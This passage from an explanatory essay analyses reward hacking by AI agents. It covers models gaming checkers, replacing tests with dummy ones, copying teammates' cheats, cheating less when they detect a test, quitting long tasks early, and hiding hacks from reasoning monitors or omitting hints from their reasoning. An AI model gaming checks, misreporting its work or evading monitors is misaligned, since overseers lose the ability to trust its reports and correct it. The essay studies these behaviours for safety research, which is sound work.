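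The shortcut model doesn't predict that higher stakes always increase cheating, so this alone doesn't count against it. In the hard coding task example, raising the reward for passing from 1 to 4 makes honest work slightly better than the shortcut (2.60 against 2.58), because saved effort matters less when more is at stake. If nobody audits and the loophole is both easier and more likely to win, the shortcut is the better choice at any stakes, and threats should have no effect. But the model can't explain why agents in that position so often played honestly. It also treats a threat in a prompt as though it changed the reward, whereas a trained agent's habits depend on the rewards it received in training.

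Some older models did respond to pressure. In a chess task where the agent could alter the game instead of playing it, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that four of five models cheated when told to perform at all costs. One of the four was Claude 3.7, which had not cheated under the ordinary prompt in an earlier test by the research group Palisade.

### After the first hack

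Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle per run, with 20 runs each. The models remembered the earlier games in a run. They often needed several games to discover the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive".

A less dramatic explanation is that the first hack takes more effort because it includes searching the folders, which later hacks do not. In a Gemini run, the model noted that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game and checked whether the same approach would work again. An agent that compares effort with reward would reuse a hack that worked, but a version of the shortcut model that considers one task at a time would not predict this.

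Part of the pattern may also come from mixing different agents. Suppose half of all runs come from an agent that always hacks and half from one that never does. The overall hack rate is 50%, but the rate after an earlier hack is 100%, even though hacking once has no effect on what either agent does next. The delay before the first hack suggests that discovering the hack matters too. Moving the file between games would help separate the explanations. If the agent repeats the hack because it already knows where the file is, hacking should drop whenever it has to search again. If it is continuing a pattern in its own transcript, it should keep looking for the file.

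### Copying a teammate

An agent can also learn of a loophole from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of each other's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

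In the shortcut model, an accepted cheat is evidence that nobody is checking, so the agent lowers its estimate of the audit risk. If that were the main reason, a rejected cheat should have the opposite effect. In the worked example, an agent facing a 30% audit risk goes back to honest work once the risk passes 37%, and seeing the same trick fail should raise its estimate above that threshold.

Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled as accepted, but most also copied it when it was labeled as rejected. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The verdict makes some difference, so agents do take detection into account, but the difference is much too small for detection to be the main explanation.

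A cheat in the shared record also shows agents how to cheat, whatever its label, which saves them the effort of finding a loophole. This explains some of the copying, but not why an agent would copy a method that it expects to fail, even an easy one. Know-how also explains less when agents move to a different problem. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and a blank record, the cheating rate was 70% among those who had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had also been blank. Imitation is a simpler explanation for both results. Language models learn from text in which each document tends to resemble the ones before it, so a record full of cheats strongly suggests that the next submission will be a cheat too. Researchers could test this by describing the same exploit in a security notice instead of a teammate's submission. If agents only need the know-how,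 they should use the exploit just as often.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The shortcut model treats each agent's choice separately, so its predictions of a team's behaviour don't account for this difference. If an overseer rejects a cheat but leaves it in the shared record, it may lead to several more.

### Long software projects

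Games are short, and the agent loses little by playing honestly. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours, such as writing a C compiler from scratch. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 tasks, then used a judge model to help examine all 1,300 runs for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that deliberately bypassed the checker. These are minimum figures, because the audit would miss cheating that left no trace.

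Desai and colleagues also found that attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. The shortcut model usually relies on an assumed value for this ratio, and the 0.1 used in the worked example falls within the measured range. The measure is crude because the model's own writing makes up only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest is earlier text that the software feeds back in at every step. It still supports the premise that cheating on such tasks takes far less computation than doing them.

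Several agents cheated only after trying to do the work. One spent about 25 steps on a rewrite of Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, before concluding that the job was infeasible and planning to replace the existing tests with 3,005 dummy ones. Another worked on the C compiler for some 500 steps before it began handwriting outputs to match the visible tests. This behavior fits the fallback plan in the shortcut model. But an agent that falls back late should use more tokens than an honest one, and the exploit runs generally used fewer, so most of the cheating agents must have given up on honest work early, if they tried it at all.

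To cheat, an agent needs a promising loophole as well as a hard task. In an analysis of 526 failed runs, covering half of the tasks, 25 of the 61 failures on one task were reward hacking. The agent had to build a tool that gives the same answers about Java code as an existing one, so there were reference answers to look for. On another task, matching two networks of proteins, agents ran out of time more often than on almost any other, but none of the 61 failures was reward hacking.

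The audit identified 132 submitted exploits, none of which earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. Under the shortcut model, cheating on SWE-Marathon was therefore pointless, but the agents had no way of knowing this. They behaved as if the checker were as weak as others they may have encountered in training, as one would expect if cheating were a habit.

All the models faced the same tasks, so difficulty alone cannot explain how much they differed. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 together took a step towards an exploit in 19 runs and submitted one in 2 of those runs, while GPT-5.5 took such a step in 57 runs and submitted an exploit in 52.

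The software around a model also matters. Reward hacking made up 24% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and 57% in Terminus 2, an open-source alternative. A typical run used 4.8 million tokens in Codex and only 0.4 million in Terminus 2. Reward hacking thus accounted for a larger share of failures in the tool where the model did less work, but the low token count could be a result of the cheating, because cheating shortens a run.

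### How often current models cheat

Early evidence suggested that cheating would grow with capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on flawed rewards and found thresholds at which behaviour changed abruptly. In a traffic simulation, the proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the intended objective was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway. Larger ones learned to keep the car parked on the slip road, which raised the average speed but prevented its passengers from completing their journey.

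Language models seemed to show the same pattern. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues asked models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o1-preview often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after learning that normal play wouldn't work. This fits the shortcut model well, since that information lowers the expected value of honest play. The evaluation group METR then found OpenAI's o3 cheating on realistic research tasks, in 30% of runs according to Roth and colleagues. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), its staff first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then found many more cases when they read every run on the affected tasks, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

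Evidence on the newest models is mixed. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute still found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). But in December, the security company Gray Swan published much lower rates for some models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

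| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models tested, the seven that took shortcuts least often all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This could be because they were trained better, or because strong models find these tasks easy and so save little effort by taking a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.7's low shortcut rate on SWE-Marathon supports the training explanation, because those tasks were hard for it and every other model.

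Less reassuringly, some models may recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task with a planted temptation, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental weakness in a real benchmark task. These are quick experiments on a few tasks, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are a good reason not to treat 4.1% as the rate in everyday use. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice is helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them identical scores.

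### Effort or desperation?

An alternative to the shortcut model is that heavy training pressure produces something like desperation. A model trained on millions of attempts in which only success was rewarded might try anything after repeated failure. This would explain why agents turn to exploits after deciding that a job is infeasible, and why they hack more in harder games. It would also fit a comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on the same tasks.

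The two accounts make the same prediction about hard tasks but different predictions about threats. If desperation drove the hacking, telling an agent that it will be replaced if it loses should increase hacking, but in Roth and colleagues' games it made little difference or reduced it. A desperate agent should also search harder for a hidden answer, but agents hacked less when the file was harder to find. A third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round, before they had received any verdict on their work. The comparison between the DeepSeek models doesn't favour the desperation account either, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful shortcut without making the model desperate.

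But threats in a prompt are a weak substitute for pressure in training, so these results don't rule out desperation. A better test would give an agent a series of impossible tasks, then an easy one with an obvious loophole. An agent that weighs effort against reward should do the easy task honestly if that takes little more work than cheating and avoids the risk of getting caught. If the earlier failures still made the agent more likely to cheat, even though they gave it no information about the new task or its checker, the shortcut model would need another term.

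## What compute budgets do to an agent's choices

A compute budget can influence an agent's choices only if the agent adjusts how much it thinks to how useful more thinking would be. An agent that wrote about the same amount on every task would run out of tokens on the long ones. Current models adjust only roughly, and their estimate of the remaining budget can matter as much as the budget itself.

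### How well models ration their thinking

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave four DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 logic puzzles that can be solved in two ways. Each puzzle lists between 3 and 16 on/off variables and a series of trials. Two of the variables determine the output by a stated rule, such as "on only if both are on", and the model has to find that pair. It can check one pair at a time against all the trials, which takes little memory. It can also go through the trials and eliminate every pair that doesn't fit, which is often quicker but requires keeping track of up to 120 pairs.

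The models mostly checked pairs one at a time when there were few variables, and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. They eliminated less when the rule was "on if exactly one is on", and the Qwen models hardly ever did. A likely reason is that if the rule is "both on", a single trial with the output on rules out every variable that was off. Under the "exactly one" rule, a trial rules out some pairs but usually leaves every variable in play, so the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of.

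Hu and colleagues found that the models changed method in a sensible direction, but didn't show that they chose the best one. This evidence is weaker than their conclusion that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. The number of possible pairs and the number of trials predicted the choice of strategy only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit. The study also didn't measure how much effort each strategy took or work out which was best once effort was counted.

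Models seem worse than people at knowing when to stop. The models in Wang's comparison wrote more when they failed at visual puzzles, unlike people. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people on these puzzles, and about two thirds as large on a set of intuitive-reasoning questions. The result was less clear on a third task, about relations between items. Analysed separately, the models' successful attempts were longer too, but each model made only five to eight errors. In failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the models carried on despite writing more signs of trouble, such as "wait" and "hmm", than in successful attempts of the same length.

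Agents can overspend on easy tasks as well. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent asked to replace one email icon on a web page with another that is already in the project. It may spend several minutes rereading the site before making a two-line change. They measure the waste as

$$\frac{C_{\text{actual}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

where *C*<sub>min</sub> is the cost of the cheapest reliable way to do the task. An agent that spends five times the necessary effort scores 4. Their remedy is to estimate what the task needs, do the minimum, and look further only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, this policy succeeded every time, as did the best alternative, while using 91% fewer tokens and opening 92% fewer files. The simulator assumes that the agent can always make the edit, so these figures compare policies and do not measure how wasteful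 real agents are. When Yin and Feng had GPT-4o edit a real software library, the over-reading was milder.

"Look further only if a check fails" is good advice when the check is strong. For the shipping bug, the passing patch that takes the least compute is the line about 25-kilogram parcels, and an agent following this advice would have no reason to look further.

### When an agent thinks it is running out

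A model's *context window* is the limit on how much text it can process at once. In 2025, the AI company Cognition noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. When Cognition's engineers switched on a window of a million tokens but capped use at 200,000, the model behaved normally.

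The shortcut model can explain this. An agent that expects to be cut off halfway through a repair gives the repair a low chance of success, so wrongly believing it is short of room makes the shortcut more attractive, just as a real shortage would. Cognition's fix comes close to an experiment on that belief, because it changed how much room the model thought it had while limiting how much it could use. But Nolan gives no rates, so it's hard to say how large the effect was.

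Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long coding jobs too early. Summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to prevent this, so an engineer's system cleared the context window and handed the work to a fresh agent with notes. The behaviour was largely gone in Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" with that model.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured this "context anxiety" in 1,585 attempts by six models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves. A panel of language models checked each attempt for statements that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity. The researchers could then separate failures where the model gave up, citing a lack of resources, from those where it tried and got the answer wrong.

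| Model | Failures from giving up | Failures from inability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

After each attempt, the researchers also asked the model to estimate how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had expressed anxiety overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the model expressed anxiety. Correct answers were also 54% longer.

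It is less clear that the anxiety caused the failures. A model that writes "this is too long" may be reporting a belief that made it stop, or it may be explaining an attempt that was already going badly. The token estimates can't show which, because they came afterwards. Among wrong answers, those that expressed anxiety used more tokens than the others, so the models didn't always give up early. The worry was also sometimes reasonable. If a move takes ten tokens to write, listing 4,095 moves takes about 41,000 tokens, and a model that writes the list in both its reasoning and its answer needs about 82,000. The models' limits were typically between 60,000 and 128,000.

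Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no expressions of anxiety. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. Detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. However, this training could teach a model to omit expressions of anxiety without changing its beliefs. Accuracy is a better test, and it rose only from 76.7% to 83.3% with five disks (two more of 30 puzzles solved) and from 3.3% to 6.7% with seven (one more of 30). The strongest evidence that filtering out anxious solutions helped is that a control model trained on all correct solutions, including anxious ones, solved only 46.7% of the five-disk puzzles.

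To test more cleanly whether a model's belief about its remaining budget affects when it gives up, researchers could vary how many tokens they tell the same model it has left, while keeping the puzzle and the real limit fixed. If it gave up more often when told a lower number, the belief would be causing the difference.

### Models that manage their own context

Newer models can sometimes free up space in their own context windows. In most agents, the surrounding software summarises earlier work when the window fills up. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting the model decide when and what to summarise. They tested four models on 90 questions about US government finances and 22 machine-learning competitions, with windows from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

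At 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the finance questions rose from 21% to 56% when it managed its own context. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely managed its own context. When warned that space was running out in a 64,000-token window, it usually gave its answer, while the other models mostly wrote a summary and carried on. An early answer isn't necessarily a shortcut, since the model may already have found what it needed. But at small budgets, Opus did worse managing its own context than with automatic summaries.

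These models could also see how much of the window they had used, and the instructions told them to consider summarising only at 85%. When Devoto and colleagues removed that instruction, Kimi K3 first summarised at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token window, instead of about 84%, and Opus did so at 16%. Without the instruction, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the automatic method with windows of 128,000 tokens or more, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. So showing an agent how much of the window it has used doesn't by itself prevent it from summarising too early. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, since Kimi's developers penalised overly long runs.

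### Charging for tokens in training

De Sabbata and colleagues showed that a small penalty per token can make models use fewer tokens without making them less accurate. A large penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. That penalty is a thousand times the one in the worked example, although the answers were also far shorter than in that example. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a school mathematics problem fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

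On those figures, the average reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. The model got worse at mathematics because the designers had set the compute penalty high enough that using less compute raised the reward even though accuracy fell.

The usual repair is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, used such a reward to train a small controller that watches another model reason and tells it to continue, hurry, skip steps or stop. A correct answer of length *L* earns

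$$R = r_{\text{correct}} + \eta\,\frac{L_{\max} - L}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

where *L*<sub>max</sub> and *L*<sub>min</sub> are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct answers to the same problem, and η is the size of the bonus for brevity. Every wrong answer gets the same penalty, whatever its length. With the controller, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote 53.3% less and its average accuracy rose by 4.7 points. The controller also worked on models it had not trained with.

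*HMPO* (2026) is stricter. It multiplies the accuracy reward by a brevity reward, so a correct answer that exceeds the length budget gets no reward, the same as a wrong answer.

Both rewards stop a model from benefiting from short answers that the checker rejects, but not from short answers that the checker wrongly accepts. If a real repair of the shipping bug and the much shorter special case both pass the test, Wen and colleagues' formula gives the special case the whole bonus and the real repair none. Under HMPO's formula, the real repair may earn no reward. These rewards suit mathematics problems with known answers much better than code with a single visible test.

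*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) presents a more cautious method. It penalizes length only on problems the model has already mastered, and only when the reasoning exceeds a "safe length" based on the model's own correct solutions. The method shortened reasoning by 20–40% with similar or better accuracy. It also keeps the penalty off hard problems, where the agent in the worked example takes the shortcut.

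Models can also avoid a penalty on reasoning tokens by moving their reasoning into the answer. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a model that was penalised only for the tokens in its written reasoning. The model ended that reasoning early and continued it in the answer. Someone measuring the length of the written reasoning would have thought the model was reasoning less.

Developers can train agents to respect whatever budget the user states, instead of penalising compute use at the same rate everywhere. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compared eleven rewards for this. Penalising overspending made agents succeed within budget much more often than rewarding success alone, and the agents learned to adapt to the stated budget and the task's difficulty. A penalty that rose smoothly with overspending most often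 gave the highest success rate, while a fixed penalty generally gave the best compliance with the budget, so a developer has to decide how bad it is to go slightly over.

Even an instruction to write less can lower quality. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding models to write less, found that the instruction, combined with other changes, made their code worse, and removed it four days later.

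### Do budgets lead to undisclosed shortcuts?

The closest evidence is about whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable*, Little (2026) trained two Qwen models with length penalties and tested them on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. The trained models wrote much less and kept most of their accuracy. The hints influenced their answers about as much as before, but a monitor reading their reasoning had more trouble detecting that influence.

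Longer reasoning isn't always more revealing, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that giving models more room to reason during training may limit gains in how well their reasoning can be monitored, even when it improves their performance.

This evidence gives some indirect support to the prediction that charging for tokens or tightening a budget makes undisclosed shortcuts more common, but it doesn't show that this happens. In Little's experiment, the influence stayed roughly constant and only the mention of it declined. There seems to be no published experiment that varies the price or the budget, counts illegitimate shortcuts with a reliable check, and then looks for each one in both the report and the reasoning. Planted loopholes like those of Roth and colleagues would make such an experiment fairly easy to run.

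### When more thinking makes a decision worse

A generous budget can also lead an agent to worse decisions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that an extra step of thinking can make decisions worse on average for language-model agents, which both propose actions and judge them. In the standard theory, an extra step can waste effort but doesn't make the decision worse on average, because a good reasoner ignores unhelpful results.

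One study examined agents that can compare or try out several actions before choosing one. A common rule is to do this when the model is uncertain. On a fact-checking task, greater uncertainty went with more benefit from the extra computation for a Llama model (correlation +0.43) but less benefit for a Phi model (−0.16). In settings where uncertainty strongly signaled whether extra computation would help, using that signal in the wrong direction lowered success rates by 23–37 points, to below what the agents achieved with no extra computation.

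Li and colleagues explain the reversal by supposing that agents are uncertain for two different reasons. Sometimes there are several good options, and comparing them helps more as uncertainty rises, at a rate β. At other times the agent lacks the information to judge any of them, and comparing them helps less as uncertainty rises, at a rate α. If a share *p* of situations are of the uninformed kind, the overall correlation is roughly

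$$\rho \approx \beta - (\alpha + \beta)\,p$$

With α and β both at 0.4, the correlation is +0.2 when *p* is 25% and −0.2 when *p* is 75%. A coding agent that hasn't opened the shipping rates file is in the uninformed position, so comparing ten guesses about the bug won't help it much. It should use its tokens to read the file instead.

Their solution is to use experiments to learn when extra computation helps. At randomly chosen steps, the system runs both the ordinary action and the one chosen with extra computation from the same starting point and records which does better. It then learns, separately for each model and task, which features of a situation predict a benefit. A developer who sets budgets by how uncertain or difficult a task looks should run a similar check, since a rule that works for one model may worsen another's performance.

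### Setting a budget

Token prices, hard caps and stated budgets all save computation, but they push an agent towards shortcuts in different ways.

| Limit | When it matters | How it can favour a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token in training | On every task, through the habits it leaves | Longer methods earn less, even when there is room to finish them |
| Hard cap | When the agent runs out | Honest work gets cut off, and repeated cut-offs in training teach the agent to avoid it |
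| Stated budget | From the start of the task | Honest work looks unlikely to finish, whether or not the figure is accurate |

A stated compute budget can change an agent's choice of method even if nobody enforces it. A hard cap can't affect that choice if the agent has never hit it and doesn't know about it, though it can still ruin the agent's work.

Budgets should scale with difficulty. In the worked example, honest work takes 10,000 tokens on the easy task and 40,000 on the hard one. A 20,000-token limit on both leaves enough for the easy task but rules out the typical honest repair on the hard one, so the agent must choose between the shortcut and giving up. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for developers, recommends measuring how many tokens a representative set of tasks uses without a budget, then starting near the 99th percentile. This is sensible, but if the agent already special-cases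 its hardest tests, those runs will use few tokens, and a budget based on them will be too small for real repairs. The measurements should come from runs whose work has passed a strong check.

The agent should also have an accurate count of its remaining budget. Cognition's trick of showing a large context window and quietly capping its use worked for Sonnet 4.5, but an agent that plans for a million tokens and gets 200,000 may start a job it can't finish. Accurate countdowns take some care to build. Anthropic's version counts down the tokens in a task as the model works, and a new request from the user is supposed to start a fresh budget. For now, though, the countdown includes earlier requests that remain in the conversation, so it may show fewer tokens than the model has left.

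Finally, an agent that runs short of compute needs an acceptable way to stop. In the worked example, the shortcut is worth 0.585, so if a partial result earns nothing, the agent has an incentive to fake the repair. Anthropic's countdown is advisory and lets the model finish by summarising what it has found, while a separate hard limit prevents runaway spending. A good partial result for the shipping bug would be a list of the files the agent had read and a note that the cause was still unknown, with the test left failing.

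The limit can also pause the work instead of ending it. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gave an agent writing a market report a deliberately low cap of ten cents. The agent stopped after eleven tool calls, having spent twelve cents and written nothing. Its files and conversation stayed intact, and when Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the report for $1.83.

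## Why a shortcut goes unreported

After an agent adds the line about 25-kilogram parcels, it still has to write its report. It can write "fixed", or it can admit that the patch handles only the tested weight. This is a separate choice with its own payoffs, because the shortcut is already in the code and the agent has already used the tokens.

### The payoff from keeping quiet

An agent that says nothing gets the reward *R* if the patch gets past both the checker and any audit, and pays the penalty *F* if an audit catches it. Let *d* be what it earns by admitting the shortcut. Silence pays when

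$$(1-q)\,p_s R - qF > d$$

In the worked example, staying silent is worth 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.605, so the agent won't admit a shortcut when admitting it earns nothing (*d* = 0). In that case, silence remains the better choice until audits catch about 83% of shortcuts.

Punishing admissions makes this worse. Suppose the overseer treats an admitted shortcut exactly like a caught one, withholding the reward and imposing the penalty. Then *d* = −*F*, and the inequality reduces to

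$$(1-q)(p_s R + F) > 0$$

which holds at any audit risk below 100%. An agent that confesses is certain to pay the penalty, while a silent one has some chance of escaping it. Stricter audits may deter this agent from taking the shortcut, but they never give it a reason to confess to one it has already taken.

The effort of writing the admission hardly matters. At the example's price of compute, a 40-token sentence costs 0.0002.

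The inequality favours silence only if an admission lowers the agent's reward, and often it doesn't. A checker that only runs the test gives the same reward whatever the report says, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the special case. That may be why so many agents in *BAITBENCH* openly presented their shortcut as a success. An agent also gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its written reasoning if nothing in training scores that reasoning. If the reasoning still omits the shortcut, overseers need either evidence that something in training did score it or a different explanation for the omission.

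### Incentive, no need and no outlet

One explanation, *incentive*, is that training penalised admitted shortcuts, so the model learned not to admit them. Suppose eight patches special-case the test and pass. In four of them, the written reasoning mentions the special case, and a penalty cuts their reward from 1 to 0.5. The group's mean is 0.75, so the four that mention it get an advantage of −0.25 and the other four get +0.25, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update makes the model less likely to mention the special case but does nothing to discourage special-casing. A real repair would also score above average, but real repairs may be too rare early in training for this to help much.

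Another possibility is that the model didn't need to write anything down. Written reasoning helps a model compute because each new token can build on the ones before it. Tracing the overcharge through a dozen files may be impossible without notes. But returning a fixed price for one weight takes a single line, which a capable model can write without working anything out, so its reasoning may never mention the shortcut. This can't explain why the report also omits it, because an agent doesn't write its report in order to think.

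Finally, there may have been *no outlet*. Many training environments contain nobody to report a failure to, so training never reinforces reporting one.

| Explanation | Where the agent should be silent | When silence should be most common |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Wherever the penalty applied | After long training under the penalty, and only about things the grader dislikes |
| No need | In its written reasoning | When the shortcut takes the model little computation, whoever is reading |
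| No outlet | In its report | On tasks that resemble training tasks without a user |

A shortcut counts as undisclosed only if the agent mentions it in neither its reasoning nor its report, so a single case may need two explanations. For example, the agent might have had no need to mention the shortcut in its reasoning, and it might have learned to end every report with "fixed" during training that involved no users.

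### Penalties on written reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested the incentive explanation directly at OpenAI in 2025. While training a reasoning model on coding tasks, they had another model read its written reasoning, and they penalised reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to cheat without writing down that it meant to, and most of the cheating continued.

Google later did something similar by accident. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in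 the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things, and the 61% is easy to misread. If the number of hacks rose in line with the 26%, every 100 hacks at the start of training became 126 by the end. Silent hacks quadrupled from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks when training ended, apparently in fewer or milder words.

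In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, as the incentive explanation predicts. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking. The incentive also can't fully explain why hacks go unmentioned, because about one in nine already did when the run began.

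Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) had already recommended in January that AI companies avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. Following this advice removes the direct pressure on reasoning to look nice, but some indirect pressure may remain, since the same model writes both the reasoning and the report, and a habit trained into one could spread to the other.

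### Hints that models use but don't mention

Models also often fail to mention a shortcut when nothing in the experiment punishes them for disclosing it. In 2025, Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one. A hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or an answer hidden in what looked like the question's metadata. The researchers first checked that a model had used the hint, then whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

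In one of the more compromising hints, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, saw the answer and had to decide whether to use it. If the models were hiding what a grader would dislike, they should have mentioned hints of this kind least. R1 did mention them less often than average, at 19%, but Claude mentioned them more often than average, at 41%. The incentive explanation therefore fits R1 but not Claude.

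Most of the results fit better with the explanation that the models didn't need to mention the hint. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing about the hint. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

Anthropic also trained Claude to make more use of its written reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. If models mention only what they need to write down, this training should have increased mentions. Mentions did rise at first, by a relative 63% on one set of test questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20%. The test questions may have been too easy for the training to matter. Anthropic acknowledges that the questions didn't require written reasoning, and that a model might have to mention its real method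 on harder tasks.

The models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, which doesn't fit this explanation, since copying an answer is equally easy whatever the question.

In a further experiment, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to exploit the hints on over 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it admitted this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so admitting to the hint would have neither raised nor lowered it. A model that rarely mentioned hints at the start could therefore go on leaving them out.

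Models often left out the hint and also invented an argument for the answer it gave. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint says the answer is fish. The model argues for fish at length and never mentions the hint. It had no need to mention the hint, but that doesn't explain why it invented an argument. It may have done so because models learn from text in which people defend their answers and hardly ever admit to taking them from a leaked answer sheet. A model could then argue for fish out of habit, without planning to mislead anyone.

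These were contrived quizzes, and the models are old. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often, which makes this kind of test less informative about newer models.

Little's finding that length penalties made the influence of hints harder to detect also supports the no-need explanation. When every token lowers the reward, a model can raise its reward by dropping sentences that don't help produce the answer.

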